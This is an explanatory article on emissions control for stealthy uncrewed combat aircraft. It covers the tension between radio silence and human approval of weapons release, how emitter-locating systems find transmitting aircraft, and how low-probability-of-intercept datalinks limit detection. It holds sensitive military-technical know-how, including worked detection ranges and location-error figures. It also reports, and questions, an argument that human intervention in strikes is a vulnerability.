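# Radio Silence, Stealth and Human Control of Uncrewed Combat Aircraft

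## Radio silence and weapons release in uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed combat aircraft carries and releases weapons with no one on board, then flies home, unlike a cruise missile or a one-way drone. The people responsible for it sit in a ground station, on a ship or in a crewed fighter nearby. They communicate with it by datalink, a radio or optical connection that carries data between aircraft, satellites and ground stations. The aircraft sends its position and sensor data over this link and receives the operator's orders, including permission to drop or fire a weapon, which air forces call weapons release.

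Some of these aircraft are also stealthy, meaning that they are designed to reduce the radar echo, heat and other signals by which a defender might detect them. Because a defender can also detect radio transmissions, commanders may order a stealthy aircraft to stop transmitting even when no enemy is interfering with its radios. A crewed bomber under that order loses some coordination, but its pilot can still look at the target and decide whether to attack. An uncrewed aircraft under the same order can't send its sensor data to its operator, and the order tends to apply close to the target, where the defences are thickest and somebody has to decide whether to release the weapon.

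### Emissions control

The military term for such limits is emissions control, or EMCON. The standard US definition, which McGovern (2025) repeats for Army units in *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, is "the selective and controlled use of electromagnetic, acoustic, or other emitters". The purpose is to get the best possible command and control while limiting detection by enemy sensors, reducing interference between friendly systems and protecting any deception plan. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), published by the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, defines EMCON more plainly as deliberate restrictions on the use of radios, radars and other emitters.

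The definition of emissions control includes command and control, so emissions control involves a trade-off. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares it to a dimmer rather than an on/off switch. A fleet might turn off everything, leave on only the navigation radars that thousands of civilian ships also carry, keep satellite links that are hard to intercept, or let one ship use its radar and pass the results to the rest. Under radio silence, the strictest setting, an aircraft transmits nothing but may still receive.

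McGovern, an Army captain writing about armoured units, warns that stricter levels of radio silence leave commanders less able to steer their forces, change the plan or get updates. He concludes that strict levels suit operations with few decisions to make, such as defence, and that in an attack the benefits of robust communication probably outweigh the danger of detection. This advice is hard to apply to a stealth aircraft, which is on the attack but depends on staying unnoticed to survive.

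### Why a small radar echo is not enough

A radar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Engineers measure the strength of an aircraft's echo as its radar cross-section. The distance at which a given radar can detect the aircraft varies with the fourth root of that number, so cutting the cross-section by a factor of 10,000 shortens the distance to a tenth. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game*, the defender then notices the aircraft later, has less time to fire missiles at it, and cannot keep it as far from the target.

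A stealth aircraft's shape and materials weaken its radar echo but do not hide its own transmissions. A defender can detect signals from the aircraft's radar or datalink without any echo, and can locate their source with several receivers (an emitter-locating system). Stealth doctrine therefore combines a weaker echo with transmissions that are hard to intercept, as Kostis (2025) describes in *The Future of Stealth Military Doctrine*. Kostis also points out that even a defensive jammer can reveal the aircraft, since some missiles home on jamming.

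Radio silence helps an aircraft most before radar has shown the defender where to look. Kostis stresses that every aircraft shows up on radar at some distance, and that the B-2 bomber, nearly invisible to the short-wavelength radars that guide weapons, returns a considerable echo to long-wavelength ones. The Naval Institute's article makes a similar point about ships. Once a battle is fully under way and the enemy knows where they are, the need to find targets and communicate outweighs the benefit of hiding. An aircraft that has just dropped a bomb may be in much the same position.

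### What an aircraft transmits

A combat aircraft usually carries several kinds of transmitter, and most of them have little to do with its operator.

| Transmitter | What it does | Role in contact with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Sends pulses and reads the echoes to find aircraft, ships or ground targets | None directly, though its picture may be what the operator wants to see |
| Identification transponder | Answers a coded radio query so that friendly forces hold their fire | None |
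| Radar altimeter | Bounces a signal off the ground to measure height | None |
| Voice radio | Carries speech to controllers and other aircraft | Small; on an uncrewed aircraft it may relay the operator's voice |
| Datalink | Carries position, status and sensor pictures out, and commands in | Nearly all of it |

An uncrewed aircraft can switch off the first three and stay under control, but it loses a function with each one. Without identification replies, for instance, its own side is more likely to shoot it down. Cameras and satellite navigation can replace some of the information from the radar and altimeter without transmitting.

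Radio silence is difficult to apply to the datalink. A position report or a command to attack or turn back takes very little data. Live video takes much more, and the aircraft must transmit it for as long as someone is watching. Engineers can make the link harder to detect, for example by using a narrow beam, so a commander has intermediate options between full video and no transmission.

Kostis proposes a more radical remedy, autonomous craft that can coordinate their movements without sending signals. Kostis argues that such craft are harder to detect and that human intervention "can be a vulnerability". The argument about detection is sound but limited. In the essay, Kostis proposes an untested future concept and treats the operator only as a source of radio traffic.

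### Transmitting and receiving

An aircraft under radio silence can still receive signals. Receivers emit practically no energy, so the aircraft can pick up satellite navigation signals, warnings about enemy radars, and orders broadcast by a satellite or distant station. Navies have long worked this way. The Naval Institute's article describes one-way messages from shore giving silent ships the enemy's location. It also recommends the submarine practice of agreeing on times when a vessel may briefly transmit.

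Armies call the practice radio listening silence. McGovern describes a 1988 exercise in Germany in which the US 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles more than 150 kilometres in 42 hours under listening silence. The division had rehearsed the move, and it posted military police and staff teams at the refuelling and maintenance halts to direct traffic and pass on the few reports that were needed. It kept human control by posting people where decisions would arise, but an uncrewed aircraft over enemy territory has no halts where people could be posted.

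Some equipment cannot receive without transmitting. McGovern notes that the Army's vehicle-tracking system does both continuously whenever it is on, so a unit that wants to stay silent must also stop receiving through it. A datalink that requires a reply to every message would pose the same problem. A silent aircraft can receive orders only if it has a link that lets it receive without transmitting.

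The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the US doctrine on the subject, separates listening, which finds, locates and tracks transmitters, from attacks that degrade or disrupt a system. Jamming is an attack that floods a receiver with unwanted energy so that the real signal gets lost. According to McGovern, Russian forces in Ukraine have located drone control stations by their transmissions in order to shell them, and have jammed the links between stations and drones.

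Radio silence and jamming have almost opposite effects on the link between an uncrewed aircraft and its operator. A silent aircraft can receive orders but cannot report what it sees. An aircraft whose receiver is jammed may not receive orders, but its reports may still get home unless the enemy is also jamming the receiver there. Silence is also voluntary, so the aircraft's own side can end it at any moment by accepting the risk of detection, whereas a jammed crew has to find a way around the interference or wait for it to stop. Whether a silence that commanders choose can excuse leaving the decision to attack to the weapon is a separate, moral question.

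### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an unplanned attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If an uncrewed aircraft on its way to bomb a bridge passes a mobile missile launcher that was not in the plan, the launcher is a pop-up target. The bridge is a pre-planned target because people chose and approved it before take-off.

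Finding the launcher means detecting a possible target with a sensor. A camera can do this without emitting a signal, and the aircraft does not need to transmit yet.

Fixing the launcher means identifying it and establishing exactly where it is. Under Air Force doctrine, identification means determining whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then its type, then, if possible, its intent. If a person is to identify the launcher from the aircraft's own sensors, the aircraft has to transmit a picture at this stage, and this is the first point at which radio silence and human control conflict. Tracking keeps the launcher in view. If the sensors lose it, it may have to be identified again, so one picture sent early may not be enough.

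In the step that doctrine calls "target", staff decide whether to strike. They assess the likely harm to civilians and check the strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders governing when force is allowed) and the list of places nobody may strike. They also choose a weapon and obtain approval. The Air Force warns that this can be the slowest step. Much of the work happens at a headquarters, but if no other sensor has seen the launcher, staff there must judge the target from what the aircraft sends them.

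Headquarters confirms that the target is hostile, then sends the order to engage to the weapon's operator. Doctrine calls for the order to be "sent to, received by, and understood by the operator". In a crewed bomber, the operator is in the cockpit. With an uncrewed aircraft, the order must also travel from the operator to the aircraft, which can receive it while keeping radio silence but cannot confirm receipt.

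Assessment after a strike determines whether the weapon worked. Pictures are useful here too, but the attacking aircraft may not have to transmit them. A satellite or another aircraft may supply them, or the attacker can carry its recording home. Waiting for the pictures delays the decision on whether to strike again.

The bridge is an easier case because people on the ground can identify it and decide to attack it beforehand. Planning for such targets usually runs 72 to 96 hours ahead, and once the joint force commander has approved the missions, the authority to attack passes to the operators who fly them. The silent aircraft then needs only to find the right bridge and perhaps receive a late order to cancel. But if a column of refugees has started across in the meantime, the aircraft may be the only means of detecting them.

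Air Force doctrine also lets commanders shorten the process for unplanned targets by passing the authority to attack to an aircrew, together with criteria that must be met before release. A crew member then looks at the target and judges whether it meets the criteria. When a silent uncrewed aircraft receives the same authority, software makes that judgment, even though the paperwork could look identical.

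### In the loop, on the loop and out of contact

Officials describe these arrangements by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the aircraft fires only if a person approves that particular attack. For example, it sends the operator a picture of the launcher and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. The aircraft might report that it will fire at the launcher in thirty seconds, then do so if no one cancels.

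Radio silence undermines both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control, because the aircraft can receive signals but does not transmit. An in-the-loop operator gets no picture on which to base an approval. An on-the-loop supervisor could still send a stop command, but cannot tell when one is needed.

The official US categories are a little looser than these. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons counts a system as "in the loop" if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This definition includes missiles that guide themselves after launch, and it allows the operator to select the target hours earlier. A weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention is fully autonomous, or "out of the loop". US policy does not ban such weapons, and governments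 have no agreed international definition of them. The term remains in dispute even within the Pentagon's own debate, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed aircraft is programmed to do when contact with its operator ends. A typical programme might have it climb, fly to a set point, circle there while it tries to reconnect, and then go home and land. That programme needs changing for radio silence, because the aircraft is out of contact on purpose and a rule that sends it home after two minutes without a link would end every silent mission.

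The Pentagon directive also requires a weapon to keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended for the attack. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. A silent aircraft would have to transmit to request that input, so if it may not transmit, it must break off.

### What is public

Much of the operational detail is secret or restricted. The Air Force's targeting doctrine is public, but it refers to a fuller manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which is restricted and has some appendices on the military's secret network. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, even the complete list of US joint doctrine requires a military access card. McGovern found that unclassified Army doctrine gives little guidance on how to put emissions control into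 practice and no sample procedures. Air forces have good reason to withhold how long a particular aircraft stays silent on a strike and what its software may do during that time.

Outsiders can still work from the physics of radio and the record of past wars, including strikes that crewed stealth aircraft flew in radio silence. Manufacturers and air forces have published some flight-test results, and photographs and video show parts of the Chinese and Russian programmes. Researchers have written scenarios and run experiments with operators. Governments have issued rules, and philosophers and lawyers have argued over what those rules should be.

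## How a transmitting aircraft is detected and located

Doubling the distance between a radio transmitter and a receiver cuts the received power to a quarter, because the same energy is spread over four times the area. A radar signal weakens this way both on its way to the aircraft and on its way back, so the echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, and doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth. A signal from the aircraft's own radio travels only one way to a listening receiver, so its power falls only with the square of distance.

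Leaving out losses in the equipment and the air, TU Berlin's *The Radar Equation* gives the power of an echo as

P_r = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

Here P_t is the transmitted power and λ the wavelength. G is the antenna's gain, meaning how strongly it concentrates energy compared with an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. R is the distance and σ the aircraft's radar cross-section. For a signal that travels straight from the aircraft to a receiver, the formula is shorter:

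P_r = P_t G_t G_r λ² / ((4π)² R²)

where G_t and G_r are the gains of the transmitting and receiving antennas. Engineers mostly use this one-way version for warning and listening receivers, according to RF Cafe's *One-Way Radar Equation / RF Propagation*, which reproduces a section of a US Navy handbook. The radar cross-section does not appear in it, so stealth shaping makes no difference to the result.

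Suppose, using invented but reasonable numbers, that a radar transmits 100 kilowatts through an antenna with a gain of 3,000, and a stealth aircraft with a radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres is 200 km away. The aircraft scatters about six millionths of a watt. If it then switches on a 200-watt radio, it emits about 30 million times as much power as it scatters. The radar makes up only part of this difference because its designers know exactly which pulse to look for, while a listener may have to pick an unfamiliar signal out of the noise.

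### The horizon as the real limit

Engineers do these sums in decibels, in which every 10 dB is a factor of ten. For example, a 200-watt radio transmits at 53 dBm, or 53 dB above a milliwatt. Suppose it operates at 1 GHz with an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. If the listener has an antenna with a gain of ten (10 dBi) and a receiver that can just detect -90 dBm, a trillionth of a watt, the signal can lose 53 + 10 + 90 = 153 dB on the way and still be detected. In free space, a 1 GHz signal loses that much after about 1,065 km.

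The Earth's curvature blocks the signal long before that, because radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres, and the maximum line-of-sight range is the sum of the aircraft's and the receiver's horizon distances. For a receiver on a 10 m mast, that range is about 425 km (412 + 13) when the aircraft flies at 10,000 m and about 54 km when it flies at 100 m.

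Published figures for real systems follow this pattern. In *Warsaw Pact / Russian / PLA Emitter Locating Systems / ELINT Systems*, the Australian analyst Carlo Kopp (2008) reproduces Russian data for the Valeria-E system. The data give a range of 450 to 500 km against a transmitter at 10,000 m and 60 to 70 km against one at 100 m. They also give a range of 800 km or more against the radar of an American early-warning aircraft. For an aircraft at 10,000 m, that range would require a receiver at about the height of Everest, unless the atmosphere bent or scattered the signal.

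Free-space detection range varies with the square root of power, so a hundredfold (20 dB) cut in the power sent towards the listener shortens it only tenfold. In the example, turning the radio down from 200 watts to about 32 does not reduce the distance at which the aircraft can be detected, because it only brings the free-space range down to the horizon. To reduce the range to 11 km, the radio would have to transmit just 20 milliwatts or direct its energy away from the listener.

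Signals can sometimes be detected from beyond the radio horizon. The Czech company ERA's *Passive Long-range ESM Surveillance System* advertises a receiver that does this using signals scattered by the lower atmosphere. Janes (2021) reported a bearing accuracy better than 0.5 degrees for such signals. At 700 km, the range ERA claims, an error of half a degree would misplace the aircraft sideways by about 6 km. The Czech defence ministry has approved the purchase of three receivers for $94 million, according to Militarnyi's *ERA to Supply Czech Army With Latest PLESS Radars*. ERA says they can track aircraft and drones as well as ships, so flying low may offer less protection from passive receivers than the simple horizon formula suggests.

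### From a signal to a position

A receiver with a directional antenna can measure the bearing of a signal, which places the aircraft somewhere along a line. A second receiver some distance away gives another line, and the aircraft is where the two cross. A bearing error causes a larger position error at longer range, so an error of one degree at 200 km shifts the line by about 3.5 km.

Time difference of arrival locates an aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches different receivers, rather than by measuring angles. Radio travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so if one receiver picks up a pulse a microsecond before another, the aircraft must be 300 metres closer to the first. On a map, the points that fit this difference form a hyperbola. A third receiver gives another hyperbola, and the aircraft is where the two cross. Finding its height as well takes a fourth receiver, as *Impact of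 Altitude, Bandwidth, and NLOS Bias on TDOA-Based 3D UAV Localization* (2025) explains in its account of a drone experiment. Only the receivers need synchronised clocks, so the method works without the aircraft's cooperation.

The accuracy depends heavily on direction. For example, three receivers might stand in a straight line, 30 km apart, with an aircraft 200 km directly in front of the middle one. Each receiver times the signal to within 10 nanoseconds, the time the signal takes to travel 3 metres.

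If the aircraft moves a kilometre sideways, the difference in arrival time between the two outer receivers changes by about 990 nanoseconds, which is easy to measure. The resulting error in sideways position is about 14 m.

The wavefront is slightly curved, so the outer receivers get the signal 7.46 microseconds after the middle one. If the aircraft moves a kilometre further away, to 201 km, the curve flattens and the delay shortens by only 37 nanoseconds. The error in range is therefore about 330 m, more than twenty times the sideways error.

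At 400 km, the sideways error doubles to 28 m and the range error quadruples to about 1.3 km. Halving the spacing between the receivers also quadruples the range error. If the aircraft is in line with the receivers, beyond either end, the time differences are the same at every range, so they give its direction but not its distance.

Errors in the receivers' assumed positions also make the aircraft's calculated location less accurate. A receiver 3 metres closer to the aircraft than its operators think has the same effect as a 10-nanosecond timing error. *Sensor Deployment Optimization for Passive TDOA Localization Under Unknown Drift Distribution* (2026) combines both kinds of error when choosing where to put receivers, and notes that synchronisation usually removes long-term clock drift.

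### Published accuracy for VERA

VERA is a Czech family of time-difference systems, so its published figures can be fairly compared with the example. The manufacturer, ERA, says the current VERA-NG is accurate to 0.01 degrees in bearing. That is 35 m sideways at 200 km, which is believable given the 14 m above. The Army of the Czech Republic's *Capabilities of VERA PSS* gives a location accuracy of 50 to 300 m for an earlier version, which is also believable if the larger number applies to range. The Russian data for Valeria-E, whose receivers stand 10 to 35 km apart, give an accuracy of 500 to 700 m in range.

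An accuracy figure is of little use unless it specifies the direction of the error and the distance to the aircraft. Espreso, a Ukrainian outlet, lists a range of 400 km "with an accuracy of up to 20 m" for VERA-NG. A sideways error of 20 m is possible, but keeping the range error to 20 m at 400 km, with the spacing in the example, would require timing to about 0.15 nanoseconds, unless the system averaged many measurements. Combining successive fixes reduces random errors, but it takes time and the aircraft has to keep transmitting.

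### The systems in service

The Czech line of passive tracking systems goes back to the 1960s. Its engineers expected NATO to jam Warsaw Pact radars heavily in a war and wanted a way to follow aircraft without them. Ramona, which entered service in 1979, took 12 hours to set up, and one version needed thirteen trucks. Tamara followed in 1987 and was carried on eight trucks. Kopp reports that its designers aimed to track an F-15 at 370 km, and that Russian sources credit it with tracking aircraft by the signals from their Link 16 terminals, the omnidirectional datalink radios NATO fighters use to share information.

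VERA-NG uses one central station and three side stations. Ukraine received four of these systems as European military aid, according to Defense Magazine's *Invisible guardians* (2025). According to Unmanned Airspace's *ERA and Czech Armed Forces test the capability of VERA-NG*, ERA reported that in trials with the Czech forces, the system tracked several types of drone from dozens of kilometres away by their continuous transmissions. ERA makes the system, and nothing in the account suggests that the drones were trying to hide.

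The Ukrainian Kolchuga system relies mainly on bearings. AIN's *Counter-Stealth Technology Flourishes In Europe* (2014) gives its range as 600 km for detecting a transmitter but only 200 km for tracking one.

China has at least two such systems. *China's Air Defense Radar Industrial Base* (Hundman, 2025), a study for a US Air Force institute, dates the YLC-20 to 2006 and the more advanced DWL002 to between 2012 and 2016. Kopp thinks the YLC-20 probably draws on documents that China obtained during a failed attempt to buy six Czech systems. The DWL002 adds a second antenna above the first on each vehicle, so that the small difference between the signals they receive reveals the target's height.

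| System | Method | Published range | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamara | Time difference, three receivers | About 445 km | Cited limit, reported by Kopp |
| VERA-NG | Time difference, four stations | Up to 400 km | Maker, ERA |
| Kolchuga | Mainly bearings | 600 km detection, 200 km tracking | Trade press, AIN |
| YLC-20 | Time difference and bearings | None published | Hundman |
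| DWL002 | Time difference and bearings, three or four stations | About 500 km | Maker's unverified claim, reported by Hundman |

Staff of the DWL002's manufacturer told reporters in 2021 that the system would detect any stealth fighter that had its radar or jammer switched on. Hundman considers it unclear how far this is true. He also reports that China tested the system against its own Dark Sword drone, which supposedly has a radar cross-section like that of the American F-22. Because the DWL002 locates aircraft by their transmissions, the test result would depend on what the drone was transmitting, how strongly and in which directions, rather than on its radar cross-section.

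These systems are often called "passive radar", but the term more properly refers to another technology, which detects aircraft by picking up other people's transmissions, such as FM radio or television, that reflect off them. A small echo helps protect an aircraft from this kind of detection, but radio silence does not. Höller (2023) reports in *Hensoldt, ERA fuse passive sensing tech in bid for Luftwaffe deal* that the Czech and German makers of the two technologies have combined them and promise more range and accuracy.

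### Kopp's objection

Kopp considers the idea of using emitter-locating systems to defend against stealth aircraft "simply not credible". A time-difference system has to receive the same emission at three or more stations, tens of miles apart. A radio that transmits in all directions reaches all of them, but Kopp argues that the narrow beam of a modern radar or directional datalink will not reach them all at once.

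A beam three degrees wide is only about 10 km across at a distance of 200 km. A beam would have to be 17 degrees wide to cover, from that distance, the three receivers in the example, which span 60 km.

Kopp then argues against several ways around this. An antenna always leaks some energy outside its main beam, in side lobes. But the stations have low-gain antennas because they must watch a wide sector, and Kopp thinks they cannot follow the side lobes of a modern high-frequency radar. Direction finders such as Kolchuga have higher gain, but they would have to be inside the main beam and pointing at the aircraft while it transmitted. A defender could arrange that by clustering several of them around the likely target, but they would then all be looking from nearly the same place, which ruins the estimate of range. Kopp also doubts the value of using the stations as receivers for a distant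 radar that floods the sky with energy, since their low-gain antennas would require an exceptionally powerful transmitter.

The remaining case is a stealth aircraft that flies into enemy airspace while its Link 16 radio transmits in all directions. Kopp calls this too unlikely to take seriously.

Kopp's objection is reasonable for a crewed stealth aircraft, but its assumption is much less safe for an uncrewed one whose operator needs to see the target. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Kopp warns that if more than two stations can detect a combat aircraft's network antennas, they could supply coordinates accurate enough for a missile shot. His objection therefore applies only to aircraft that transmit in a narrow beam, not to those with an all-round radio.

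A single station that picks up a stray signal can detect an aircraft but can't locate it, because it can't measure the distance. Detection alone is enough to raise the alarm, and a stealth aircraft loses much of its advantage once the defender knows that something is coming.

### Side lobes

The distance at which a receiver can detect side lobes depends on figures that air forces do not publish. Suppose an antenna's main beam is a thousand times stronger than the signal from an antenna that radiates the same power equally in all directions, and its side lobes are a thousand times weaker than its main beam. The side lobes are then as strong as the signal from the equal-radiating antenna. At 1 GHz, the receiver from the first example would detect them from as far away as the horizon, with a stronger signal than it needs.

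Kopp's argument is stronger at higher frequencies. At 10 GHz, a receiving antenna with the same gain is much smaller and collects a hundredth of the energy, so the free-space range falls from 1,065 km to 107 km. Side lobes another hundred times weaker would reduce it to 11 km. A wide-angle receiver would then be nearly unable to detect signals from a well-designed antenna, as he says.

This calculation assumes a receiver sensitivity of -90 dBm, but the claimed figures that Kopp quotes for Kolchuga run from -80 to -125 dBm. Across that span, the 11 km free-space range would become anything from about 3.5 km to about 620 km, which is well over the horizon. The best figure can't apply to every signal. Thermal noise in a receiver with a 10 MHz bandwidth is about -104 dBm, so reaching -125 dBm would take a narrower signal or long processing. The range at which side lobes can be detected therefore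 depends on the particular antenna, signal and receiver.

Open research was slow to take up the point. *Impact of 3D Antenna Radiation Patterns on TDOA-Based Wireless Localization of UAVs* (2019) simulated how antenna alignment affects attempts to locate a drone. It reports no known earlier study of time-difference location that accounted for antenna patterns. The Diplomat's *How Effective Is China's New Anti-Stealth Radar System, Really* (2014) expresses some of Kopp's scepticism about the DWL002 but predicts that listening systems will benefit as American fighters transmit more.

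### More receivers, closer together

A defender could place the stations close enough together for three to fit inside one beam. If the beam is 10 km wide at a distance of 200 km, the stations would need to be about 5 km apart. The sideways error would still be only 85 m, but the range error would grow from 330 m to about 12 km. Kopp's objection to the geometry of clustered direction finders also applies here.

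Many stations are better used to detect different emissions. Bearings, unlike time differences, don't have to come from the same pulse. As the aircraft turns or its beam swings to another partner, one station after another may pick it up. A combat aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 km in ten seconds, so bearings taken a few seconds apart can still produce a rough track. This works only if stations happen to be in the beam and software recognises the scattered detections as one aircraft.

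Time-difference systems can also work with fewer than the three receivers Kopp suggests they need, but mostly once they already have a track of the aircraft. *Independent estimation of aircraft positions using space-based ADS-B data* (Sirigu, Dolan and Garcia, 2025) describes an algorithm that treats the aircraft's predicted position as an extra measurement, so that two satellites suffice. The algorithm is a prototype for airliners that have lost satellite navigation. In simulations, its errors grew sharply when it had no reported position to start from, and an enemy stealth aircraft is unlikely to provide one.

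### Receivers overhead

Satellites can receive signals from aircraft that are below the horizon for receivers on the ground, at least when those signals are sent in all directions. Sirigu, Dolan and Garcia (2025), in *Satellite wide area multilateration solution, applications, and benefits*, used receivers on the 66 Iridium satellites, about 780 km up, to locate airliners from the arrival times of their transponder signals. They processed about 8.5 million transmissions, from 1,472 aircraft, that three or more satellites had received in one day over the North Atlantic. On the one flight they show in detail, most position errors were below half a nautical mile (about 900 m).

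That is impressive for receivers that far away and moving at orbital speed. But the airliners were cooperating by broadcasting a standard signal in all directions. The signal included an identity code that let the software match the same message at different satellites, and the calculation used each aircraft's own report of its height. The work shows that a defender with the right satellites could locate a transmitter that broadcasts in all directions over the open ocean. It does not refute Kopp's argument about beams, because a three-degree beam pointing straight up is only 41 km across at 780 km, far too narrow to reach three satellites.

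A single satellite can locate a transmitter on the ground. As the satellite passes over, the frequency of the signal it receives shifts, and the pattern of the shift can be used to calculate the transmitter's position. *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026) reports single-satellite experiments with jammers of satellite navigation. Jammers are easy to locate because their signals are strong and last a long time. An aircraft is harder to locate because its own unknown speed also affects the shift, and it may transmit only briefly.

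The same paper notes that when many transmitters are active, the software has to sort the measurements by transmitter before it can locate any of them. This is hard when the number of transmitters is unknown and keeps changing. Methods that skip the sorting need more computing power than small satellites usually carry. Over a battlefield crowded with radios, this difficulty may protect a quiet aircraft better than distance does.

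Aircraft can also carry receivers at ordinary flying heights. Two aircraft at 10,000 m are within each other's radio horizon out to about 825 km, nearly twice the range for a receiver on a ground mast. A few airborne receivers could surround a transmitter, which ground stations near a border cannot do, but they could not all be inside one narrow beam while surrounding it.

### From a location to a missile shot

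A good fix on an aircraft can still have a range error of 330 m, which is too large for most warheads, so the missile needs its own seeker to find the aircraft at the end of the missile's flight. If that seeker is a radar, the aircraft's small echo again makes it harder to detect.

A radar can use the fix to concentrate on one small patch of sky instead of sweeping all of it, which gives it a better chance of detecting a weak echo. Kopp expects the DWL002's height measurement to be particularly useful for this, and thinks a sufficiently accurate system could also send course corrections to a missile in flight. He had seen no hard evidence that China was connecting its listening systems to its missile batteries, but did not think it would be technically difficult. In Europe, ERA signed a partnership in 2024 with Hensoldt and the missile maker Diehl Defence. The Czech Ministry of Defence's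 *Subgroup on Passive Surveillance Systems Meets in Prague* describes early talks about building listening systems into European air defence.

All of this has to happen while the information is still current. Espreso gives an update time of one to five seconds for VERA-NG, which is fast enough against an aircraft that keeps transmitting. If the aircraft stops transmitting, a minute later it could be anywhere within 15 km of its last known position. The range equations can't be used to work out how quickly a real battery gets from first detection to launch, or how often its missile then finds a stealthy target, and makers' brochures omit both.

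A fighter can use a less precise fix than a missile, because its pilot can fly to within a few kilometres of the fix and search with an infrared sensor or by eye. If the transmitting aircraft has come to destroy a mobile launcher, the launcher's crew may not need a fix at all, since a warning and a rough bearing are reason enough to drive away.

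## How much an aircraft can transmit without being noticed

A receiver detects a transmission only if it collects enough energy to tell the signal from noise. An aircraft can therefore transmit unnoticed if very little of the signal's energy reaches the enemy's receivers. Engineers call a datalink built for this purpose a low-probability-of-intercept link. How well it works depends largely on how much the operator needs to see, because a long message is much harder to hide than a short one.

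### The size of the message

A 100-kilobyte picture of a target (800,000 bits) takes 0.8 seconds to send at 1 Mbit/s and 80 seconds at 10 kbit/s. A yes or no takes less than 0.1 seconds at either rate, even if addressing and encryption bring it up to 100 bytes.

| Message | 10 kbit/s | 200 kbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or status report, 100 bytes | 0.08 s | 0.004 s | 0.0008 s | 0.00008 s |
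| Target picture, 100 kilobytes | 80 s | 4 s | 0.8 s | 0.08 s |
| Large radar image, 37 megabytes | 8 hours | 25 min | 5 min | 30 s |

Ghashghai (2004), in *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, treated sending a large radar image as the most demanding case for a fighter or bomber. The aircraft could send less data by compressing the image, or by sending only the few areas that software picks as likely to contain a target. Ghashghai left compression out of the calculations because it can remove detail that people need to identify a target. If the image is cropped, the operator sees only the areas the software picked and would not see, for example, an ambulance parked just outside them.

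Only the picture has to leave the aircraft, which can receive the answer in silence.

### Narrow beams

At a distance R, a beam with an angle θ is 2R tan(θ/2) wide. A 3-degree beam at 200 km is therefore 2 × 200 × tan 1.5°, or about 10 km, wide. As a rule of thumb, the beam's angle in degrees is 70 times the wavelength divided by the antenna's diameter. At 15 GHz the wavelength is 2 cm, so a 3-degree beam requires an antenna about 47 cm across. At 1 GHz the antenna would have to be 7 m across, which is why narrow-beam links for fighters use high frequencies.

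One antenna on the market, L3Harris' *9.5" Directional Ku-Band Antenna*, is 24 cm across and has a gain of 26 dBi, or about 400. By the same rule, its beam is about 6 degrees wide and spreads to about 20 km across at a distance of 200 km.

These widths mark where the power has fallen to half, so a receiver slightly outside them still gets a strong signal. The beam also continues past the friendly receiver, and anyone in line behind it can pick up the signal as far as the horizon. When an uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the crewed fighter controlling it, its beam points back towards home, but the fighter's replies go forward over enemy territory. The exchange may therefore expose the fighter more than the uncrewed aircraft.

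Keeping the beam off the ground is difficult at ordinary combat altitudes. For an aircraft 6 km up, the horizon is about 2.1 degrees below level, and a partner at the same height 250 km away is about 0.8 degrees below level. That leaves 1.3 degrees between the partner and the horizon, so the whole main beam, out to where it fades to nothing, must be narrower than about 2.6 degrees. Ghashghai gives a limit of 3 degrees for this case and doubts that fighters could meet it. Pointing the beam up at a relay aircraft at an altitude of 20 km is much easier, because a beam 20 degrees wide is narrow enough at ranges up to 100 km.

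Designers can weaken an antenna's side lobes by feeding less power to its edges, but this widens the main beam, so the antenna must be larger to compensate. In one of Ghashghai's examples, an antenna needs 256 elements to carry 10 Mbit/s over 250 km, and 512 if its side lobes must also be 25 dB (about 300 times) weaker than the main beam.

### Power, bandwidth and time

Suppose two aircraft 200 km apart both carry the L3Harris antenna and exchange data at 1 Mbit/s. Under Ghashghai's assumptions about receiver noise and signal quality, the sender needs only about 16 milliwatts in clear air. Suppose also that the sending antenna's side lobes are 25 dB weaker than its main beam, and that a listener on the ground has an antenna with a gain of ten. If the listener adds up the energy in the right 1 MHz band for one second, Ghashghai's formula for a simple energy detector gives a 90% chance of detection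 at about 85 km.

Less power would shorten the detection distance, but a link needs some power in reserve. Ghashghai allows 10 dB for rain and another 10 dB as a margin. An aircraft that always transmitted with this reserve would use 1.6 watts, and the detection distance would grow tenfold, to beyond the horizon. It could instead adjust its power to the conditions, but only if its partner kept reporting how well the signal was arriving. Flying closer together helps more. At 20 km instead of 200, the sender needs a hundredth of the power, and a listener has to come within about 9 km to detect it.

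Spread-spectrum radios distribute the signal over a much wider band than the data require, following a secret pattern. The friendly receiver uses the pattern to reassemble the signal, but a listener without it has to search the whole band and takes in all its noise. If the example's signal is spread from 1 MHz to 100 MHz, the listener has to receive ten times as much power to detect it, which shortens the detection distance from 85 km to 27 km. The increase is only tenfold because the listener has to distinguish the signal from random variation in the noise, which grows with the square root of the bandwidth. Spreading a 100 Mbit/s link in the same proportion would take 10 GHz, more than the entire 12–18 GHz band.

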